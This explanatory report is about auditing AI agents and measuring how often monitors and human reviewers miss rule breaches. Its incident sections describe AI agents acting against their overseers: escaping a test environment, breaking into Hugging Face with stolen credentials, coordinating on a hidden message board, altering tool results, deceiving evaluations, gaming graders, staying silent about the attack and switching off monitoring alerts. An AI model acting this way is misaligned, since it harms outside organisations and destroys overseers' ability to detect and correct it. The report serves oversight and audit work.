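By reviewing a random sample of runs, the company can estimate how often the agent breaks its rules, including in ways that every other channel missed. Reviewing alerts settles individual cases quickly but gives no information about runs without an alert. In a reconstruction, the auditor starts from a known breach, such as the unapproved pump order, and looks for its cause and for other breaches with the same cause. If the agent accepted the pumps by email because the ordering system was down, the auditor would read every other email the agent sent during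 the outage.

Comparing orders with approvals is cheaper with fixed rules than with people, but the company needs people to judge whether a price was reasonable, whether an excuse is valid, or which of two conflicting instructions the agent should have followed. It also needs someone to be accountable for the conclusion. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems collect evidence and propose explanations, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion has to sign it. If the company ends a contract because of a finding, the provider can ask that person to defend the finding.

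### How many runs to read

Suppose a share *b* of runs contains a breach and the auditor reads *n* runs chosen at random. If the auditor recognises every breach, the chance of finding none is (1 − *b*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that figure must be no higher than 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *b*).

| Share of runs with a breach | Runs to read if the auditor catches every breach | Runs to read if the auditor misses half |
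|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 199 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If the auditor misses half the breaches, the company needs a sample twice as large, because a missed breach looks the same as a clean run. In general, the company can replace *b* in the formula with *b* multiplied by the share of breaches the auditor catches.

The first two rows match the rate measured in *Gram* (2026), where Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs. The simulations gave the models an incentive to sabotage their work, so an agent that orders pumps may misbehave less often, in which case auditors would need a larger sample.

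The same arithmetic applies when the auditor finds no breaches. If 1% of runs contained a breach, 300 random runs would all be clean only about 5% of the time, so after 300 clean runs the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs checked. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 breaches in 100,000 runs. If the auditor misses half of the breaches, the company can only conclude that the rate is below about 2%.

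These formulas assume the sample is a small part of the total. If the agent makes 200 large purchases in a quarter and 20 lack approval, a random sample of 40 has a 99% chance of including at least one of the 20. If only four lack approval, the chance drops to 59%. The auditor has to draw the sample from a list that includes purchases agreed by email.

### When to sample by risk

When breaches are rare and the company knows where they are likely to occur, random sampling wastes most of the auditor's time. An auditor who samples by risk might read only emails to suppliers that mention a price but have no matching order. If 5% of these emails commit the company without approval, reading 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. Sampling by risk also makes sense when a single breach would do serious damage. For example, an auditor might check every access to the personnel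 archive.

However, the company can't use a risk-based sample to estimate the overall rate. Finding breaches in 5% of suspicious emails doesn't mean that 5% of all emails contain one. The same problem affects tests of monitors. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a researcher reviewed 90 of 180 traces, chosen partly by what automatic detectors had flagged. The paper therefore applies its agreement rates only to those 90 traces, which probably included a larger share of difficult cases than the full set.

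Auditors who look only where they expect breaches will also miss new kinds of breach. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that splits traces into single actions, summarises each one and shows which actions are much more common in one group of runs than in another. A person then decides whether those actions are a problem. The purchasing company could compare runs from before and after a model update to see, for example, whether messages sent outside the ordering system had suddenly become more common. This comparison would miss a breach that was equally common in both groups, so the company should still read some randomly chosen runs.

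### How well people read long traces

People are poor at finding deliberately hidden misconduct. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes a benchmark in which agents carried out a normal task and sometimes a secret harmful one. Human readers spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript and reached an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. At that rate, reading 299 runs would take more than 500 hours. The best AI monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.87, and newer models may do better. But an unapproved order is much easier to recognise than concealed sabotage if the auditor knows which records to compare.

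AI help doesn't necessarily close this gap. Redwood Research asked auditors to find sabotage in machine-learning code. The human auditors had two hours per case and received an audit by GPT-5.2, but the best auditor overall was a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an AUROC of 0.77.

A better display of the trace may also make little difference. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge an agent's answers, half of which were correct. Participants judged correctly 72.9% of the time with an ordinary trace, and 77.1% of the time with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant steps. The difference was two correct judgements out of 48.

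The new display helped participants find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. Some trusted the agent because its overall plan looked reasonable, and missed a mistake in one step. Earlier in the research, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

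People seem to look harder when something visibly fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that caused a test to fail, but when the tests passed, they often missed the mistake and were still highly confident. Many had run general checks that could not have revealed it. An unapproved order also causes no visible failure, because the supplier accepts it and delivers the pumps.

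Reviewers who notice a mistake may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the system was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). These results may not carry over to agent traces, but an auditor who caught 44% of breaches would need to read 680 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one when 1% of runs are in breach, compared with 299 for an auditor who caught every breach.

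AI help worked better on a narrower task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court filings against a list of legal requirements. An assistant that provided citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Their task is more like checking whether a purchase has a valid approval than like searching a whole trace for anything suspicious.

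People can also find evidence that a model missed after it has narrowed the search. Anthropic tested an audit on three models set up as saboteurs, and its automated auditor exposed only one. A person who read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour found the evidence against the other two. Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is a reason to have people read the highest-scored transcripts even when the automated report lists no problems.

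None of these rates will apply exactly to the company's own auditors. The company can measure its auditors' rates by adding runs with staged breaches to the sample, without telling the auditors which ones, and then use the result in the sampling formula. A second person should check the answer key, because even carefully reviewed labels contain errors. METR (2025) expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong in one part of its collection of agent transcripts.

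### What many alerts do to reviewers

Reviewers become more lenient as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone.

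The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality. However, reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits declining attention better than trust based on equally careful checks.

Some users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a manager who sees only "Approve order 4417?" has little basis for judging the order.

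A company should therefore limit how many alerts each reviewer receives. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500, and argues that the second may be less safe because the reviewer's attention runs out. Its results on fatigue come from modelling, not from observing reviewers. Still, at ten minutes per alert, the 36 alerts a day that Snowflake's service could produce would occupy one reviewer for six hours.

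When reviewers tire, they may spend less time on each case while approving the same share, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Another sign of fatigue is that complex cases take them no longer than simple ones. The company has to measure reading time, since the time between submission and review can be misleading. In the study of code reviewers, that interval rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions waited longer in the queue. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals.

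Reviewers also work faster if they don't have to gather the evidence themselves. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, sends a case to a person when its AI judges disagree, a judge has low confidence, or the evidence is ambiguous. The reviewer receives the rule, the disputed part of the trace, the state of the system before and after, and the reason for the disagreement. For the pumps, this would include the email to the supplier, the list of approvals, and the open orders on both days. It would be sensible to hide the judges' verdicts until the reviewer has reached one, so that the reviewer doesn't just agree with them.

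### From a flagged act to a finding

A flag means only that an act looks like a breach. To confirm that it is one, the auditor first determines which instructions and rules applied at that moment and which took priority. In one test from *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), an agent must bring a store of records below its size limit, but deleting everything the instructions allow isn't enough. The remaining records are under a legal hold, which forbids deleting them. An auditor who looked only at the instruction to shrink the store would blame the agent for leaving it too large, although stopping was the right choice.

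The auditor then checks whether an exception applied. If production had stopped and no manager had answered within two hours, the emergency exception to rule (a) applied and there was no breach. If the agent waited only ten minutes because the factory was flooding, it broke the rule, but perhaps for a good reason.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as an intentional violation and proposes distinguishing the reasons an agent might give for it. An agent offers an excuse when it argues that complying was out of its control, and a justification when it argues that it acted rightly and should not face a penalty. The paper reserves the term "explanation" for cases where an agent breaks a rule openly because it wants the rule changed. The auditor has to check each claim against the evidence before accepting it.

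Applied to the pumps, their categories lead to different responses.

| Finding | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional breach | The approval system wrongly showed that a manager had approved the order | Repair the system |
| Justified exception | The factory was flooding and the agent couldn't wait two hours | Record the breach but waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | The agent announced that it was breaking the rule because the limit endangered workers, and accepted the consequences | Apply the penalty and review the rule |
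| Direct disobedience | The agent ordered without approval to finish sooner and hid it | Apply the penalty and improve monitoring |

The fourth type of disobedience in the paper is trolling, where an agent publicly breaks a rule in order to be punished. A purchasing agent is unlikely to do that.

Recording a justified breach as "breached, waived" keeps it in the statistics. If managers waive the penalty for ten flood purchases in a year, the company can see that rule (a) needs a better emergency exception. If auditors marked those purchases as compliant instead, nobody would notice that the rule needs changing.

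The scheme has not been tested in an experiment, and it depends heavily on the reasons the agent gives. A language model can write a convincing justification after it acts, so the auditor should look for what the agent knew beforehand. If the first message about the flood arrived after the order, the flood can't have been the reason. The scheme also treats any breach that fits no other category as direct disobedience. An agent whose valid excuse is missing from the log would then appear to have broken the rule on purpose, so "breach, cause unknown" would be a fairer finding. Slavkovik and colleagues let the institution change a classification when new evidence appears, as long as it records the change, but leave appeals to future work.

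Even careful auditors will disagree about some cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The company should have two auditors judge some of the same cases separately. If they often disagree about one rule, the rule probably needs clearer wording.

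### An audit in seven steps

An auditor's conclusion is also less convincing if the purchasing department can influence it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a seven-step audit that makes such influence visible. The table shows how the steps apply to the purchasing agent.

| Step | What the auditor records | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | The agent's accounts, tools, spending rights and memory, and the agents it works with | Compare the inventory with the company's account directory |
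| 2. Control and payment | Who deploys, hosts, pays and can instruct the agent, and who does so for the auditor | Read contracts and payment records |
| 3. Shared components | The models, tools and rule sets that the agent and any auditing AI actually loaded | Check the configuration in use |
| 4. Evidence | Where the orders, emails and approvals came from, and what each export leaves out | Grade a sample of the records again |
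| 5. Tests | How the agent responds to staged cases, such as a supplier who offers faster delivery if it skips approval | Repeat some of the tests |
| 6. Conclusion | Whether the agent complied, signed by a named person who was free to refuse | Confirm that the person had this authority |
| 7. Report | The conclusion, the independence grades, and the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates if known | Trace each conclusion to its records |

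The first step might reveal that the agent has a mailbox that the monitoring service doesn't read. The staged cases in step 5 should come from a system that shares as little as possible with the agent, to avoid shared blind spots.

The audit receives three grades from 0 to 3. One is the evidence grade described earlier. Another measures how little the agent and any auditing AI have in common, from 0 for the same model and tools to 3 for no shared trained component or for fixed checks that anyone can repeat. If the provider won't disclose which components it uses, this grade can't exceed 1. The remaining grade depends on who controls and pays the auditor:

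- 0 if the agent or the people operating it review their own work;
- 1 if another team in the same organisation and reporting line does the audit;
- 2 if the company hires and pays an outside firm;
- 3 if a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the company's internal audit team uses a second agent with the same model and relies on the provider's ordinary logs. The audit's grades are 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. Switching to another vendor's model and tools would raise the overall grade to 1. Hiring an outside firm as well wouldn't raise it further until the company had better records.

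Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated what share of faults different auditing arrangements might detect. In their model, an outside firm that used the agent's own model family detected and reported 8.9% of the faults it was worst at finding. For an internal team with independent technology and the best records, the figure was 51.6%. These results depend on assumptions, including that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and an outside firm 90%, and they leave out anything the human auditors discover on their own. They are a useful warning against hiring an outside auditor that relies on the agent's own model family, but not a forecast of what either audit would find.

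The overall grade can hide such differences. The internal team in this example gets a 1 overall because of who controls it, yet it detected more than the 45.8% detected by an audit with a 2 on every scale. A company comparing auditors should therefore ask for all three grades.

### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in requiring audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The law requires large developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build weapons or escapes its developer's control. An independent auditor must also check each large developer every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.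 In July 2026, neither California nor New York required such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations.

The Illinois audit examines the developer's procedures. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it also assesses internal controls. If a developer has promised to monitor its agents, the auditor may need to read some traces to check that it did, but doesn't have to determine how often the agents broke their rules. The audit also measures developers against frameworks they wrote themselves.

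Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer can't have any financial interest in each other beyond the audit fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the fee can't depend on the result and that the auditor must have access to the materials it needs. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement would probably score 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

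New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to examining conduct. Since 2023, it has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, which check how a tool treats different groups of applicants. The law's definition of independence covers the auditor's interests but not whether the auditor uses the same model as the tool.

Neither law applies to an agent that orders pumps, so if the manufacturing company wants an outside audit of that agent's conduct, it has to arrange one itself. Its contract with the provider should give the auditor access to complete traces and the right to run staged tests, because the provider has little reason to grant either once a dispute has begun.

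## Who noticed first in documented incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI took another week to find out that the agents were its own, although about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on a shared board and writing out their reasoning. The table compares this case with others from 2026. Some delays are given as ranges because only the month of one event is known.

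| Incident | Obligation broken | Who noticed first, and by what sign | Delay | Evidence that led to no alarm or no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in three outside organisations, from April | Stay within the test | Anthropic itself | 91 to 120 days from the first breach to disclosure | Probably Anthropic's own test records |
| Message board among OpenAI's agents, from 13 May | Use the package server only for software; no forbidden internet access | An internal team that saw an agent using the board | About 13 days | The agents' messages and reasoning |
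| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | Stay within the rights granted for the test | OpenAI's security monitoring, from a scan of its network | One day to the first alert, nine until OpenAI took the server offline | The first alert, after which the test continued |
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | No unauthorised access to outside systems | OpenAI, apparently from old logs | 44 to 74 days until OpenAI knew, 84 until Australia's government did | OpenAI's logs since June |
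| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Attack only the assigned target, in the assigned way | Hugging Face, from the intrusion into its own systems | Two days until it cut access, nine until OpenAI made the connection | The agents' messages and reasoning; OpenAI's earlier alerts |
| Tests at the UK AI Security Institute, July | Stay within the test | The institute's security monitoring, from unusual data transfers | Contained about an hour after detection | None known |

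This table includes only breaches that someone found, so it can't show how often each channel detects a breach. It probably also contains too many conspicuous breaches, since a scan or a large data transfer is easier to notice than a single visit to a website. Most of the cases happened in training or tests, some with safeguards switched off, and a deployed purchasing agent may behave differently. Most of the accounts also come from the companies involved.

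The Medicare case shows that the delay depends on who needs to act. OpenAI learned in August that an agent had entered the portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and told the government on 10 September. OpenAI could correct its own tests in August, but the agency had no reason to examine its portal until it was notified. OpenAI knew about the entry for between 10 and 40 days of the 84-day delay.

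### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report of August 2026. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software weaknesses, and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and another alert led responders to an unauthorised user account and to settings that had been changed. They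 took the server offline on 5 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI did well on 27 June by the definition of detection delay used so far, because the alert came a day after the takeover and reached people who could have stopped the run. They had the right evidence but misjudged it, so a more sensitive monitor would have helped little.

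A different failure kept the news from the company's leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. According to OpenAI, they still didn't know about the message board in early July, although one team had seen it in May and responders had found it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

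A company with a purchasing agent can guard against both failures with fairly little effort. Whoever lets a flagged agent continue should write down why, and someone else should read that reason the next day alongside earlier alerts about the same agent. The earlier alerts matter because a strange email to a supplier may look harmless on its own but probably won't if it is the third in a month.

### How the two companies made the connection

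Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline starts with an action by the agents on 9 July. They entered the company's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could tell that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model powered the system. By the time it published its disclosure on 16 July, it had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

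OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the research environment. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

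Hugging Face had seen the damage but didn't know who ran the agents, while OpenAI knew who ran them but was unaware of the damage. If an agent deals with outsiders, its operator should make itself easy to identify, for example by putting a staffed contact address in every email the agent sends. A supplier who receives a strange order would then know whom to contact, unless the agent hides its identity.

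Reading the agents' reasoning would have revealed the breach much earlier. OpenAI found that the models wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the evaluation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls before they take effect, on some of the recorded runs. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is good evidence that the runs contained enough information to detect the danger, but weaker evidence of how the reviewer would have performed in July, because OpenAI chose runs it already knew were part of an attack. The tests therefore can't show how often the reviewer would have interrupted harmless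 work.

### Whether any agent objected or reported the attack

The best evidence on who noticed first comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. During six days at OpenAI, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from their message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

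The investigators found no agent that reported the attack to a person or tried to. They searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents, less than half a percent, that considered alerting people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted conduct by other agents.

A few agents did object to something:

- One recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away from them.
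- Another had the means to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but continued to use stolen credentials.
- A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.
- One saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but sent the call to the message board.

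The agent behind the veto, which used the name 38148C, was apparently the same one that had found the working credentials and developed the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers. An objection to one step is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would object to the whole undertaking. The email might even have alerted a person outside OpenAI.

The roughly 500 agents that used the board but didn't join the attack also shouldn't be counted as objectors, because many of them had probably stopped running or hadn't started yet. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% joined.

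The agents generally knew that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it anyway. An AI model that analysed the transcripts found three main reasons why agents that thought about telling somebody didn't. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Some saw no way to do it ("We can notify? No user."), and none of them looked for one. Others treated the message board as the authority to turn to. A reporting tool would have removed the second obstacle, though in experiments many agents given such a tool didn't use it.

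The agents may also have kept quiet because they stood to benefit from the cheating. The investigators had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 were classified as wanting information about the program that scored their tests, or access to it. An agent that reported the others would have drawn attention to its own cheating. But the agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, as opposed to automatic checks, so fear of exposure probably explains little of their silence.

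The finding that nobody reported the attack depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they suspect that it described the agents too favorably. That bias would more likely have led it to report objections that agents hadn't made than to miss real ones. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

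Gaps in the data matter more. The transcripts cover a bit over 90% of these agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They come almost entirely from agents that had used or at least read the board, while the evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. An agent that noticed something odd elsewhere and reported it in its final answer would not be in the data. The finding is therefore strong for the agents that knew most about the attack, but it can't be extended to the rest.

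OpenAI and the investigators also seem to disagree about whether the records are intact. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had altered the displayed result of a tool call, all in small and obvious tests. The two statements may refer to different logs, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI holds them all. OpenAI also set the period for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. The two sides agreed on the investigation's seven questions. Six closely match questions the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the misconduct. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and say that they mentioned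 every important redaction.

### An alert that ended the test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with OpenAI's models and handled it faster. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. The agents may have been breaking the rules for longer than that.

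OpenAI's staff had also received a network alert, on 27 June, and let the run continue. The institute's staff had the advantage of knowing what such an alert could mean, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week earlier. Even so, the comparison suggests deciding in advance to pause an agent after any unexplained alert. This delays a test by a few hours, but pausing a purchasing agent may delay a delivery, so a company might suspend only that agent's orders above 10,000 euros.

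This kind of monitoring wouldn't catch most of the purchasing agent's breaches. The agent emails suppliers all day, and a message that accepts a quote for 14,000 euros looks like any other on the network. At the institute, data transfers revealed what the agents were doing because the tests should not have produced those transfers.

More discoveries followed within two days. On 29 July, Irregular, which runs security tests for OpenAI, told it about another incident in its own evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in tests dating back to April. NPR reports that Meta has also said it found its systems breaking in where they shouldn't. Breaches that had gone unnoticed since April came to light within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, probably because companies had started looking for them. A company that learns of a breach elsewhere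 should search its own records for the same pattern, even if its monitor has raised no alert.

In a test in May, Google's Gemini stopped by itself. This is the only incident here in which the agent's own restraint decided the outcome. But an agent can stop without reporting what it did. If the purchasing agent opens a personnel file, recognises its mistake and closes the file, it has still broken rule (c), and the company won't find out unless the agent mentions it or somebody checks the archive's log. The employee whose file it was may have a right to know.

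### Searching old logs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to search its records for other incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the records totalled roughly 50 petabytes and that OpenAI expected the search to take months. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, including four Australian government bodies. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident it had found.

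Close reading is expensive even when AI does most of it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the review costs OpenAI more than 500,000 US dollars a day. Wijk and colleagues used about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing credits, or roughly 300 dollars for each transcript they received, though some of that went into analysing the message board.

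In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. The review of old logs revealed this to OpenAI only on 29 September, 91 to 120 days later. OpenAI informed the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, after a 48-hour review. This was the sixth Australian government website for which OpenAI had sent a notice.

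Notice came much sooner after discovery than in the Medicare case, but nearly all of the delay came before discovery. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the last June records on 28 September, one day before they were needed. The company with the purchasing agent should consider this when deciding how long to keep full inputs.

The number of notified organisations can't be used as a count of breaches, because one run may have touched several websites and several runs may have touched the same one. OpenAI also says that in some cases its models used internet access in unintended ways, or the restrictions on them were, in retrospect, not ideal. If nobody had restricted an agent, it may have broken no instruction, although the website's owner could still regard the access as unauthorised. Then the developer may be the one that failed an obligation.

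The review also does not provide a miss rate, the share of breaches that went undetected. OpenAI says hindsight has improved its ability to find the types of behaviour that occurred in the Hugging Face attack. A search built around those types will be best at finding similar behaviour, and the number of breaches still undiscovered would have to be estimated separately.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. It calls the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief".

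Hugging Face noticed the attack first in both the complaint's account and that of OpenAI's technical report, but the two differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it became aware only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then approached Hugging Face about the credentials. OpenAI's monitoring would deserve almost no credit if the complaint's account is right and only some if the report's is, because the alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, after Hugging Face had already ended the attack.

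The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure can't be compared with the notices to over 100 organisations because "losing control" isn't defined.

The complaint also cites an early October report by OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in the report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If an agent can do that, the absence of alerts is no evidence that it complied.

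California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay damages and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, but the state says its subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over its incident records, people outside the company could for the first time compare its public timeline with the alerts its staff received.

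## Combining the channels and estimating what they miss

OpenAI had several channels that could have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face noticed it first. Several channels don't help much if they all miss the same breach, so a company has to know how often that happens.

Suppose the purchasing company's monitoring service misses 30% of breaches, and a second model that reviews the same runs also misses 30%. If the misses are independent, the second model misses 30% of what the service missed, so together they miss 9%. If both miss the same breaches, together they still miss 30%. Most such pairs probably miss between 9% and 30%.

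### Calculating the joint miss rate

The correlation between the misses, *ρ*, shows where a pair falls. To calculate it, score each breach 1 for a channel that misses it and 0 for a channel that catches it. The covariance of the two scores is the share of breaches that both channels miss, minus the share they would both miss if they were independent. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. If the channels' miss rates are *p* and *r*, rearranging gives

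share missed by both = *p* × *r* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *r*(1 − *r*)).

If two channels each miss 30% of breaches and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. That 19.5% is more than twice the 9% that independent channels would miss. The second model catches 70% of all breaches but only 35% of those that the service missed.

A similar calculation shows how much a larger panel is worth. If *n* independent reviewers each miss a share *p* of breaches, the average of their scores has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, so the panel carries as much information as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

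effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. However many reviewers the company adds, the effective number stays below 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

### Why copies of one monitor stop helping

Ghanem and Al-Bander explain correlated misses with a common-cause model borrowed from reliability engineering. With probability *γ*, a breach hits a weakness that all the monitors share, and every one of them misses it. For example, they may all run on a model that reads "fine by me" as an approval. Otherwise, each monitor misses the breach independently with probability *q*. The share of breaches that *k* monitors all miss is then

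*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *q*^*k*.

With a shared-cause probability of about 0.176 and a residual miss rate of 0.15, one monitor misses 30% of breaches and two together miss 19.5%, as in the example. Adding more monitors on the same model reduces only the residual misses, so the joint miss rate never falls below about 17.6%. Pairing one of these monitors with one that misses 30% for unrelated reasons would lower the joint rate to 9%.

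That lower limit assumes that some breaches are impossible for any copy to catch. They may instead just be harder to catch, so that each additional monitor has a small chance of catching them. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that such a model fits the same figures for one and two monitors but has no lower limit. The table applies both models to the example. The last column draws each breach's probability of being missed from a beta distribution.

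| Monitors | Independent misses | Common-cause model | Breaches of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17.9% | 15.0% |
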